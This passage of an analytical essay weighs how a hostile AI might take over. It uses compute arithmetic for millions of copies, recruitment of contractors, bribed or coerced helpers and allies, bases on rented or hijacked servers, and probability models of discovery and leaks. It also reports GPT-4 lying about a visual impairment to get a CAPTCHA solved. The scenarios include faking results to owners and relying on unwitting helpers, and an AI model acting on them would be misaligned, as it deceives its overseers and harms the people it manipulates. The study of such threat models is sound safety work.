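AISafety.info adds that the game must offer a large and complex range of strategies. A superintelligence could not beat a careful ten-year-old at noughts and crosses, because correct play by both sides always ends in a draw. The real world is complex enough. The website lists making money, persuading people, hacking, copying itself and inventing weapons as things a superintelligence could combine. For money, it cites Satoshi Nakamoto, who made billions anonymously by inventing Bitcoin and never had to show that they were human. The example is fair, but using a fortune to control anything is a further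 step.

A takeover might resemble chess in its complexity, but both chess players see the whole board, whereas an AI would have to guess what many of its opponents knew and intended. Hidden information makes luck more important. An expert poker player often loses single hands to beginners and wins reliably only over many hands, so an AI with one chance would be in a worse position than Magnus Carlsen in a game of chess. However, the AI might know much more about people than they knew about it, and they might not realise that it was trying to take over.

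Chess also has fixed rules, whereas people in a conflict with an AI could change the rules by cutting off the electricity to a data centre or banning a type of model. MIRI replies that the lack of fixed rules makes defence harder, because people could prepare for a hundred methods of attack and still miss the one that mattered. Both points are right, and it's hard to say which effect is larger without knowing whether people would notice the attack early.

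The biggest difference from chess is that the two sides would start with unequal resources. Carlsen would lose to a good club player if he had to begin without his queen and both rooks. At the start of a takeover attempt, people own the land, the power stations, the weapons and the computers that the AI runs on. A big enough advantage in skill can make up for having fewer resources, but we can't tell from chess how big it has to be anywhere else. AISafety.info also compares us with chimpanzees, whom we would defeat even if they united, matched our numbers and remained physically stronger. But we would do it with guns and vehicles, so the comparison assumes that the cleverer side already has better equipment.

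A chess game that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe is a better test of skill against numbers. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, played against "the world". Four world-class players suggested moves, and tens of thousands of people analysed them and voted. Kasparov won. But the world could make only one move each turn, while outside chess thousands of people can do different things at the same time.

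The analogy therefore rebuts the weak objection that nobody should fear a superintelligence until somebody can describe its winning plan. It doesn't show that a winning plan exists from where the AI would start.

### How many copies one training run buys

Karnofsky thinks even a human-level AI, not just a superintelligent one, could pose this danger. Developing such a model costs far more than running it, so a company that could afford to train one could afford to run a huge number of copies.

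The calculation counts operations, the single arithmetic steps that a computer performs, and tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces one at a time. A token is about three quarters of a word. The number of copies that could run for a year on as much computation as the training took is

copies = training compute / (compute per token × tokens per second × seconds in a year)

Karnofsky took his figures from a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra that tried to forecast AI by comparing it with the brain. He assumed 10³⁰ operations to train the model and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run a copy. The second figure replaces the middle two terms of the formula. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds of work, or roughly 300 million years, so the owner could run about 300 million copies for a year. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the American armed forces,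 including reserves, and over 5% of the world's working-age population.

Figures closer to those of present models give a smaller number of copies. Suppose that training takes 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 24 times the estimate for GPT-4 that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, and that each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ operations. If each copy produces ten tokens a second, slightly above the human rate of thought that Denain and colleagues assume, the computation used for training could run about 8 million copies for a year. This is about one-fortieth of Karnofsky's figure, because the training run is 2,000 times smaller but each copy needs 50 times less computation.

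| Assumptions | Training (operations) | Running one copy (operations per second) | Copies for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2022 | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | about 300 million |
| Closer to present models | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10¹² | about 8 million |
| The same, with 6 × 10¹¹ operations per token | 5 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10¹² | about 2.6 million |
| The same training run, but each copy needs as much computation as a human brain | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10¹⁵ | about 16,000 |

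The last row uses a common but very uncertain estimate of how much computation a brain does, because nobody has built a human-level AI and so nobody knows how much computation one would need. If it needed as much as a brain, the computation used for one training run could run as many human-level AIs as a large company has employees. The present-day figures are for models that still can't do everything a remote worker can.

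Two further corrections change the estimate in opposite directions. Chips do less useful arithmetic per second when they generate text than when they train a model. If they did a third as much, 8 million copies would become fewer than 3 million. But companies usually finish a training run in well under a year. If the run took three months, the same chips would be available for four times as long, and the number of copies would quadruple.

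Denain and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI used the amount of text that OpenAI's systems produce to estimate how many human workers they could match. They put the output at about 19 trillion tokens a day in autumn 2025. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 240,000 tokens, so OpenAI's output would equal the thinking of 80 million people. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to complete software tasks that took people an hour, which would make the output equal to the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Their combined estimate was 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, and it covered only tasks that the AI could do at all.

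So several million is a reasonable guess for one leading company, even if the uncertainty covers nearly three orders of magnitude. Far fewer work together on anything. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in September 2026 that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform. The 8 million in the calculation are about 270 times as many. Anthropic's figure leaves out the copies that serve its customers, so it shows how many agents the company used for one kind of work, not how many it could run. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* notes that Claude was not yet fully autonomous in any part of that work that Anthropic measured.

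The number of AI copies could grow quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the "AI population" could grow about 25-fold a year, because models of a given ability become ten times cheaper to run and the supply of computing for them grows 2.5-fold. In Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Luke Emberson and David Roodman found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At 25-fold growth, 8 million copies would become 200 million after one year and 5 billion after two, roughly the world's working-age population. That assumes developers would use all the gains to run more copies, but they have used much of them to make better models.

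### From a large population to a takeover

Karnofsky argues that we would worry about a huge and fast-growing population of skilled people on another planet if they were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, so we should worry about an equally large population of AIs doing the same. He expects the AIs to earn money, do research and buy more computing power until their economy is as large as ours. The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks AIs are harmless because they lack bodies. But the people on the other planet would have their own farms and power stations, and we couldn't switch them off, whereas the AIs would at first run on our hardware.

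A bigger workforce also gets less done per worker, because people duplicate each other's research and some steps have to wait for others. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research speeds up with the number of researchers raised to the power 0.75. On that assumption, 8 million copies would make progress about 66 times as fast as 30,000 copies, rather than 270 times. They also consider a more pessimistic model, in which extra researchers gradually run out of work that can be done in parallel. In that model, having ten million times as many researchers speeds up technological progress only about thirteenfold, which would still be an extraordinary acceleration.

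Then there are the blind spots that copies share. If a single copy has a 10% chance of overlooking a trap and ten people check independently at the same level of skill, all ten overlook it about once in ten billion times. Ten identical copies given the same information might all overlook it 10% of the time. Statisticians describe the effect on an average of many judgements with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

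where n is the number of judges and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two of them. With a correlation of only 0.1, the average judgement of 8 million copies is no more accurate than that of ten independent judges.

Shared blind spots matter more when the copies have to judge whether a plan will work or whether the police are watching than when they are used for labour. A million copies can write a million different programs, or search a million computers for security holes, without needing independent opinions. An AI could also vary the copies by giving them different information and tools, or use other models to check its work. Shared blind spots would make a large population more likely to fail all at once, but it could still do an enormous amount of work before then.

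Bales and colleagues say the argument from numbers depends on the AIs cooperating. Karnofsky assumes they would, and notes that they could communicate easily by opening email accounts. The AIs are less certain to have the same goals. Copies that want a particular state of the world all want the same thing, but if each copy wants to keep itself running, their interests conflict when computing power is short. A copy might then gain by betraying the others to the developer in return for being left on.

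Copies of an AI can cooperate on work that people assign. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing their findings in a common forum. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, in a total of 800 hours and for about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. A conspiracy would be harder, because the copies would have to find one another and agree on a time to act without using a forum that the developer could read. Karnofsky compares them to people living under a government they hate, who mostly avoid hopeless attacks and then rise together when they see a chance. Many such revolts fail because somebody informs on the others, or because most people wait for someone else to begin.

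### Who owns the computers

All these copies would run on chips that companies own. Josh You estimates in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Denain and colleagues put the price of GPT-5's output at $10 per million tokens. At that price, a copy producing ten tokens a second would cost about $3,200 a year, and 8 million copies would cost about $25 billion a year. A hostile AI could not rent that much capacity without being noticed.

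Starting with a thousand copies would be much cheaper, at about $3 million a year, and each copy would cover its cost by earning $9 a day. If profits allowed the population to double repeatedly, it would reach 8 million after 13 doublings. That would take about a year if the population doubled every month. If it doubled only once a year, it would take 13 years, and by then somebody would probably have noticed or a newer model would have overtaken the AI. These estimates assume that the AI has obtained a copy of itself to run on rented machines. If it had to stay on its developer's computers, it would depend on the developer not looking closely.

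In the scenario Karnofsky finds more likely, owners copy their AIs because it is profitable, and put them to work in companies, factories and armed forces. The AIs behave well while their numbers grow, and would need to own little until they were ready to act. At that point, he expects them to secure a protected base with the help of human allies. In his other scenario, people are cautious and run only a few human-level AIs. That leaves large amounts of computing power on which an escaped AI could copy itself, a situation that the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". Running few AIs is therefore only a partial defence unless somebody also controls who can use the remaining chips.

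This account mostly leaves out governments. Karnofsky set his example in about 2036. At 2021 prices, a training run of 10³⁰ operations would have cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's annual output. The cost has to fall a long way before anyone can afford the run, and a state might well pay for it or control the result. That state would probably put the copies to work on weapons research, surveillance and securing raw materials before letting them trade shares or pursue science freely. Rival states might steal the model, or attack the data centres before the copies had finished their first year. Whoever owned the copies would also have to find useful work for hundreds of millions of new staff, which no organisation has ever done.

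Rivalry between states could help a hostile AI, although it would also disrupt the AI's plans. A government that feared sabotage might build secret AI sites with their own power supply and protection against missiles, which are conditions a hostile AI would want for its servers. A government that was behind in the race would have reason to deploy its systems before checking them properly, and to connect them to weapons. Karnofsky doubts that having many competing owners would protect people, because he thinks the danger depends on the total strength of the AIs if they side with one another. This argument also depends on cooperation, between different models as well as copies of the same one.

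### What each argument assumes about capability

The argument from ability requires an AI that is far better than the best human organisations using AI tools at enough of Bostrom's six activities to make up for its lack of material resources. Gradual progress weakens this argument because a superintelligence would then arrive in a world that already used human-level AIs to find security holes and watch other AIs. MIRI's side replies that people would still have to face the first AI strong enough to win with defences they had tested only against AIs too weak to win. That is true, but a defence that has stopped many weaker attackers is still more likely to work than one that nobody has tested.

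The argument from numbers works only if each copy can fully replace a skilled person, though it need not be better than one. Each copy must keep at a job for months, recover from its own mistakes and work in a large organisation without people to correct it. Present agents fall short of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites a measurement by the evaluation organisation METR that Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which is two working days. If every copy gets stuck on the third day, even millions of them can't run a takeover. They could still do great damage in tasks that break into short pieces, such as searching for flaws in software.

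Human-level AIs, which the argument from numbers requires, could help build the more capable AIs that the argument from ability requires. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a hundred thousand AIs working as expert-level researchers, most of them perhaps on the next generation of AI. There are about ten million human researchers across all fields, and the AIs' combined effort could pass theirs after seven doublings. If the feedback loop in AI research accelerates, a large population of human-level AIs may soon surpass human ability. If the loop dies out, as it did with photocopiers, a hostile AI would have to rely on numbers, and its copies would have to cooperate in secret on other people's computers.

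## How a plan could run through people, and where it could break

A hostile AI without a body could try to get people to act for it. *Memetic Judo #2*, an online essay that answers people who think such an AI is harmless, compares it with a dictator, who couldn't invade another country alone either. The comparison is right that both would rely on other people's labour. But officials carry out a dictator's orders because each expects the others to obey and fears being the only one who refuses. An AI starting from nothing has no officials, so it must give each person it uses a separate reason to help.

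### Five kinds of human intermediary

People might help a hostile AI because they don't know what they are helping with, because somebody pays or threatens them, because they believe in the cause, or because their organisation gets something in return. The AI has to supply different things in each case, and different things can go wrong.

The easiest person for the AI to recruit is a contractor who doesn't know the purpose of the job. The AI needs money, an identity that passes the contractor's customer checks, a plausible reason for the job, and instructions good enough for somebody who can't guess what they are for. Such instructions are hard to write. A builder who has only a drawing, and doesn't know that the building is a hospital, won't notice that a door is too narrow for a bed. The AI also has to take the contractor's word that the work is finished, which is another source of the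 friction that Elkus described. Most contractors will only do work that looks lawful.

A paid accomplice knows the job is illegal, though perhaps not that an AI is paying for it. The AI must offer enough to make up for the risk of prison and must have a reputation for paying, because neither side can take the other to court. The accomplice may keep the money and do nothing, demand more, or go to the police. Criminal gangs discourage this with violence and family ties, which the AI would at first lack. The AI would have one advantage over a human boss, because an arrested accomplice who has only exchanged messages with his employer has little information to trade for a shorter sentence.

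To coerce someone, the AI needs a secret that could ruin him or some other way to hurt him, and he has to believe that obeying will end the threat. Otherwise, he may as well report the threat. Frightened people also do the minimum and look for a way out. But even one victim can be very useful to the AI if he holds a powerful position. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky mentions political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AIs.

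Convinced allies may know that they are helping an AI. *Memetic Judo #2* lists campaigners for AI rights, people who think the AI is harmless, people who trust its promises, and people who want to hurt the world. The AI has to give them a cause or a promise and keep its story consistent for as long as it needs them. An ally can work without supervision and solve problems the AI didn't foresee, which a contractor won't do. But allies who believe in a cause tend to recruit their friends and quarrel over doctrine, and they sometimes lose faith. The aims of those who want everyone dead also conflict with an AI's need for a working power grid.

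An institution or government that strikes a bargain with a hostile AI can offer it land, police protection and legal cover. The AI would have to offer something of comparable value, such as military technology or intelligence about a rival. Its partner could also seize its computers, copy it, or hand it over to another state for a better offer. Governments contain factions, and the minister who made the deal may be out of office next year. An institution might also make such a bargain without realising it, as when a company unknowingly puts a hostile AI in charge of its operations. The job would still limit what the AI could do. One reader of an online discussion of takeover scenarios remarked that an AI chief executive could negotiate a merger but couldn't tell newly hired scientists to make nerve gas.

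Any ally who thinks ahead will ask why an AI would keep its promises once it no longer needs help. Karnofsky imagines a sincere offer along the lines of "We're probably going to end up in charge somehow", with better treatment for those who helped. But the ally can't check that the offer is sincere or enforce it afterwards. Payment in advance avoids this problem, so an AI with money depends much less on trust than one that can only make promises.

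### A base on human property

In Karnofsky's scenario, hostile AIs seek human allies mainly to secure a safe place to operate. As long as most of their servers are at a few sites, people can attack them or shut them down. The AIs therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and factories, do research and build robots or weapons without interference.

The AIs would give human allies valuable inventions or instructions for making money, and the allies would rent servers and buy land. The authorities would see an ordinary business owned by people. If there were only a few human-level AIs in the world, one that escaped might start smaller, with several accomplices who appeared to be renting servers for financial trading.

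Karnofsky also describes ways to get a headquarters without buying one. AIs that found security holes in their owner's systems could fake their results, so that the company would see profitable work while they used its server farm as their base. If armed forces already used AIs to operate drones and other equipment, the AIs could defend territory or offer a government their help in return for protection. They could also combine these methods, for example by faking their work until they had recruited allies and then threatening people in key positions.

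Once running, a base could earn money, expand and split into several. Karnofsky expects people would eventually hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. By then it would have weapons and human supporters. People might know that the AIs there wanted autonomy and had done unethical things, but still disagree about how dangerous they were.

The legal argument is plausible, because property law protects an owner regardless of who advises him. The comparison with small countries is weaker. Small countries have borders that other states recognise and often treaties with stronger neighbours, and an attack on them would kill many of their inhabitants. A warehouse full of servers has none of this protection, and the local police could enter it with a warrant. The servers would be much safer if a government had knowingly sheltered them, because an attack from abroad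 would then mean war with that state.

The size of the operation is another difficulty. A small firm could pay the $3 million a year for a thousand copies without attracting attention, but not the $25 billion for 8 million. If the AI divided the 8 million among a thousand sites, each would cost a manageable $25 million, but the AI would also need a thousand owners or managers. If each site had a one in a thousand chance per year of prompting a serious investigation, the chance of getting through a year without one at any site would be about 37%. Owners could also go bankrupt, fall out with their partners or die, and their heirs might want to sell.

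### The arithmetic of a long chain

A simple model shows how such a plan might break. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose each attempt at a step works with probability p, and somebody discovers the plan during the attempt with probability d, whether or not the attempt works. Discovery ends the plan. If an attempt fails and nobody discovers the plan, the AI tries again, as many times as it needs to.

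An attempt therefore completes the step unnoticed with probability (1 − d)p. With probability (1 − d)(1 − p) it fails unnoticed, and the AI is back where it started. If q is the probability of eventually completing the step without discovery, then

q = (1 − d)p + (1 − d)(1 − p)q

and so

q = (1 − d)p / (1 − (1 − d)(1 − p))

A plan of n steps succeeds with probability qⁿ.

If an AI gets only one try at each step of a ten-step plan, and each try works half the time, the plan succeeds about 0.1% of the time, even with no risk of discovery. If the AI can retry but each attempt carries a 2% risk of discovery, its chance of completing a given step before being discovered, q, is about 0.96, and the plan succeeds 67% of the time. If the risk is 10%, q falls to about 0.82 and the plan succeeds 13% of the time.

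| Chance that an attempt works | Plan succeeds, 2% discovery risk | Plan succeeds, 5% discovery risk | Plan succeeds, 10% discovery risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 38% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 67% | 37% | 13% |
| 80% | 78% | 53% | 27% |
| 100% | 82% | 60% | 35% |

In this model, an AI that never makes a mistake but runs a 10% risk of discovery each time it acts completes a ten-step plan 35% of the time. A clumsy AI that fails at four out of five attempts does slightly better if its risk of discovery is only 2% per attempt, because it can try again after a failure but not after being discovered. Competence helps mostly by reducing the number of attempts, since someone could notice any of them. Ten steps take about twenty attempts if half the attempts work, but only twelve or thirteen if 80% do.

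A more capable AI would presumably raise p, since it would write better instructions and choose its people more carefully. It would have less control over d, which also depends on how closely people watch the computers it runs on and on accidents such as a contractor's husband reading her messages. Today's agents mostly work on systems where somebody keeps records, so a plan by one of them would start with a high risk of discovery as well as a low chance of success at each step.

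An AI could reduce the risk by using fewer steps. Yudkowsky's story of an AI that orders laboratory work by post is an extreme case. Besides the laboratories, the plan needs only one person, whom the AI has "paid, blackmailed, or fooled". MIRI's *Request for concrete AI takeover mechanisms* quotes the story and asks for others, preferably using technology that scientists would expect within fifteen years.

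Some readers objected to the request itself. One called it an invitation to write horror science fiction, because it didn't state how advanced the world's technology was or how much computing the AI needed. Another offered a parody set in 1920, in which an AI takes over the world by doing arithmetic over the telephone faster than any human clerk. The joke is that such stories give the AI a future invention and leave out that everyone else may have it too. Yudkowsky's plan has a similar weakness. It involves few people because nearly all the difficulty is in one scientific step, and nobody knows p for that step. If the design needed fifty rounds of testing, the AI would have to place fifty orders and explain them to somebody.

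### What the model leaves out

Retries help in the model because each attempt is independent of the last. In practice, an attempt often fails for a reason that is still there the next day, for example because nobody with access to the building takes bribes. If each of the ten steps has a 10% chance of being impossible for some such reason, even unlimited retries can't raise the plan's chance of success above 35%. With a 2% risk of discovery and the other numbers as before, the chance of success drops from 67% to about 23%. An AI that could change its plan would lose less, but it might have to approach new people to do so.

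An AI's plan can be more likely to succeed when the risks of discovery at each attempt are linked. Suppose the watchers are equally likely to be careless, with a 2% chance of noticing each attempt, or alert, with an 18% chance. The average risk is 10%. The plan succeeds 67% of the time against careless watchers and about 3% of the time against alert ones, or 35% overall, compared with 13% if the risk were always 10%. An estimate based on average vigilance can therefore greatly understate the danger, which comes mostly from the possibility that the watchers are careless.

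Discovery also doesn't always end a plan. The police may arrest one accomplice and never learn what he was part of. If only a quarter of the discoveries in the 10% case ended the plan and the rest did it no harm, it would succeed about 61% of the time. But a discovery that doesn't end the plan may make people more careful, in which case d would rise with every attempt.

The model also leaves out time. An AI that can wait may put off a dangerous step until the right official retires or a careless company comes along. One of MIRI's readers asked why an AI should hurry at all, and suggested that it might spend fifty years helping engineers develop the technology it wanted. Waiting that long would make sense only for an AI that nobody planned to replace, and it would give every accomplice more time to reveal the plan.

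### Conquerors with local allies

People have occasionally taken over large territories with small forces. In a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Daniel Kokotajlo uses three cases to argue that an AI would not need overwhelming superiority. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and captured the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, two years later. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. By 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with around a thousand European troops.

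Most of the people who fought for Cortés were indigenous. At the final assault on Tenochtitlán, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, many from peoples who resented Aztec rule. Some cities stayed loyal to the Aztecs and others joined him but later changed sides, but enough stayed with him. Earlier, he had taken the emperor hostage and ruled the city through him for a time, until the inhabitants rebelled. The Spaniards then killed the emperor and fought their way out with heavy losses. After the war, they broke their treaties with their allies and subjected them too.

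Kokotajlo attributes the success of conquerors such as Cortés and Pizarro to moderately better technology and to diplomatic and strategic skill, which he thinks came from experience of earlier conquests. They succeeded even though Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force that came to arrest him and Pizarro fought his own colleagues. Kokotajlo suggests picturing an AI takeover in the same way, as a war between people and other people with AI advisers, in which the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers.

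Disease complicates the explanation. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, a textbook chapter, says that smallpox helped Cortés take the Aztec capital as much as military resources and strategy did. In Peru, an epidemic had killed the previous emperor and helped start the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists Spanish firepower, horses and divisions within the empires among the causes historians emphasise. Kokotajlo's best answer is the case of Albuquerque, who benefited from neither plague nor civil war, though he only wanted ports and had more support from home.

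Kokotajlo says that he is not a historian and that his cases prove nothing about AI. He denies picking them to suit his argument, since three such conquests from one corner of Europe within a few decades can hardly be luck. That is reasonable, but conquests so close in time and place also share causes, which makes them weaker evidence than three independent cases. They do show that a tiny force can win if it becomes the leading partner in other people's war, and that it can survive some desertion. In an open war the allies already know whom they are fighting for, so the arithmetic of secret plans doesn't apply.

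A hostile AI would first have to win human allies, and Cortés had some advantages in doing this. He could fight beside his allies, and they could see what his horses and cannon did. He could also claim to speak for a powerful king, which Kokotajlo thinks may have been crucial in getting him an audience. The Aztecs had no books warning them about alliances with Spaniards, whereas any government that an AI approaches today has had plenty of warning. A reader of Kokotajlo's essay asked why small groups don't take over countries more often now, and suggested that international law or the leading powers would punish them. An AI backed by one of those powers would be less likely to be punished.

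### A cult with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is nearly the opposite case. It had the people and the money, and it wanted to bring about the apocalypse. In *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied the cult's weapons programmes with the help of insiders. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and controlled about two dozen properties, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*. It was prepared to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons, and the head of its biological programme had done doctoral work in virology. As far as anyone can tell, that programme never harmed anyone, but the chemical programme killed people, most notoriously in the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

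Cult members filled several of the intermediary roles described above. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary members staffed the production sites, and many probably did not know what they were making. Each crime made it harder for people in the inner circle to leave, because they were now guilty too. The cult murdered one member who tried to leave.

Bleek concludes that biological weapons are harder to make and use than people often think, largely because the work requires practical knowledge that can't be learned from reading. An AI that directed inexperienced people by message would face the same problem. But he also blames the cult's bungling. Its leader started and dropped projects on a whim, and some members spent their time on imaginary weapons such as giant mirrors in space. A more patient planner might have done better. The case is therefore decent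 evidence that money and qualified staff aren't enough for difficult physical work, but weak evidence about how much good management could add.

Aum's failures also had little to do with discovery. In 1990 police arrested three of its leaders over a fraudulent land purchase without learning that the cult was building a chemical weapons plant on the land. The cult expected a raid and dismantled its facilities, but had resumed work by 1992. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of its buildings, and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. So an outsider can notice something odd without stopping the plan. In the model, d has to mean the chance that somebody notices, understands and acts, which is smaller than the chance that somebody only notices.

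### How long a group can keep a secret

People inside a plot may also give it away. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate how quickly that happens. He wanted to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings, so his model is about cover-ups. If N people know the secret, and each has a probability r per year of exposing it on purpose or by accident, the chance that it comes out within t years is

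L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1 − r)ᴺ))

He estimated r from three scandals that did come out, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by then.

| Scandal | People Grimes counted | Years until exposure | Leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 |
| Tuskegee study, which left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 |
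| Faulty forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 |

Grimes deliberately made the two lower rates generous to conspirators by counting whole organisations, including many staff who knew nothing. At the lowest rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% chance of exposure, and about 1,250 could keep it for ten. For groups of this size, the risk given by the formula depends almost entirely on the number of people who know the secret multiplied by the years they have known it (N × t). It reaches 5% after about 12,500 person-years at the lowest rate, but only about 210 at the FBI rate.

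Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed an error in the equations for groups whose size changes. His original curves showed the risk of exposure falling as conspirators died, which is impossible because the risk is cumulative. The correction matters for a plan that keeps recruiting, because the person-years must be added up as the group grows. His conclusions about groups of constant size still stand.

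Applying the model to a hostile AI suggests that insiders would be unlikely to expose a small plot. Twenty people who know the truth for five years add up to 100 person-years, which gives a leak risk between 0.04% and 2.4%. For ten thousand people over the same period, the risk would be between 18% and 99%. Contractors who don't know the purpose don't add to this risk, so an AI has a strong reason to rely on them and to tell the truth to as few people as possible. It would still have to trust somebody with the jobs that no innocent contractor would take.

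But the rates come from employees of government agencies, who had careers, colleagues and often a belief in the work. Strangers bribed or blackmailed by an anonymous employer are likely to be far less loyal. If each had a 5% chance of going to the police within a year, the chance that at least one in a group of twenty would do so is 64%. Grimes's restatement of the model, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, also treats leaks as "memoryless", meaning that the risk doesn't depend on what has already happened. That wasn't true of Aum, whose members became more tightly bound to the group with every crime. And the model leaves out outsiders who might discover the plot.

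In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, Hagen (2022) doubts that we can learn much from the known cases. Nobody can count the conspiracies that have stayed secret, so nobody knows what share of all conspiracies come out. Grimes admits that this could make his leak rates too high, but thinks his other assumptions more than make up for it. Hagen also points out that many conspiracies need only temporary and imperfect secrecy. This applies to Karnofsky's headquarters, which has to stay hidden only until people can no longer shut it down without unacceptable losses.

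An informer also has to convince somebody. Hagen gives examples of confessions to famous crimes that changed few minds, partly because there are so many false confessions. A few years ago, a courier who told the police that an AI had hired him might have sounded like a crank. Whether they would investigate now depends on what they have seen AI agents do.

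## Evidence on whether people do what AI systems want

If an AI's plan requires people's help, its success depends on how many of them comply. Researchers have measured compliance directly only for small requests, such as reconsidering an opinion or giving away £1. For bigger requests, the evidence comes from commercial trials, accidents and a few criminal cases.

### An opinion and a pound

The most demanding test of AI against skilled human persuaders comes from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with an AI or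 a person, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The human side included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for two four-hour practice sessions against the AI that had beaten them.

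| Persuader | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary paid participants | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI limited to human speed and message length | about 10 |
| AI without those limits | about 13 to 14 |

The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers slowed it down, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones.

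If a plan depends on people believing they are dealing with another person, the AI would have to avoid answering instantly with 300 words, because that doesn't seem human. Participants rated the slowed-down AI as more human-like. The AI would therefore lose its advantage over a champion debater, but it would still be about as good as one and could hold thousands of conversations at once.

The results also suggest that adding claims has diminishing returns. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points per doubling. If that trend continued, doubling the AI's total effect would take about 1,500 claims in one conversation, too many to read in 14 minutes. To be far more persuasive, a superintelligence would have to find better arguments or choose better targets, and these experiments can't show whether such arguments exist.

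People give up nothing by agreeing with a policy, so the opinion experiments don't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. The fourth experiment comes slightly closer to testing it. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence.

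Most of these effects faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again, typically ten months after the opinion experiments. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. When participants in the donation experiment received another pound about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what they gave.

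*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covered nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Conversations with GPT-4o immediately shifted opinions by about 10 points, compared with about 7 for a written message from the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the conversations' effect remained a month later. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) tested chatbots that argued for real candidates. The chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points in Canada and Poland, but by less than 4 in the United States, where opinions about Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were already firm.

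An AI might get someone to do one small thing right after a conversation, but if it needed a person's help for a year, it would have to keep talking to them. Repeated conversations might strengthen the effect, but nobody has tested this over such a long period. The participants had also signed up for paid surveys and agreed to talk, whereas many people delete long messages from strangers.

### Errands

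The best-known case of an AI hiring a human comes from a test that the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, ran before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. The test examined whether the model could get help from people. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block software, so it messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a visual impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. A researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser for GPT-4, which could not use one itself. The episode is decent evidence that a worker may accept a simple lie when the job takes a minute and looks harmless.

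AI agents can now post such jobs themselves on RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, where they can also choose among applicants and pay them. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles but does not give the number of completed tasks, which would be much better evidence.

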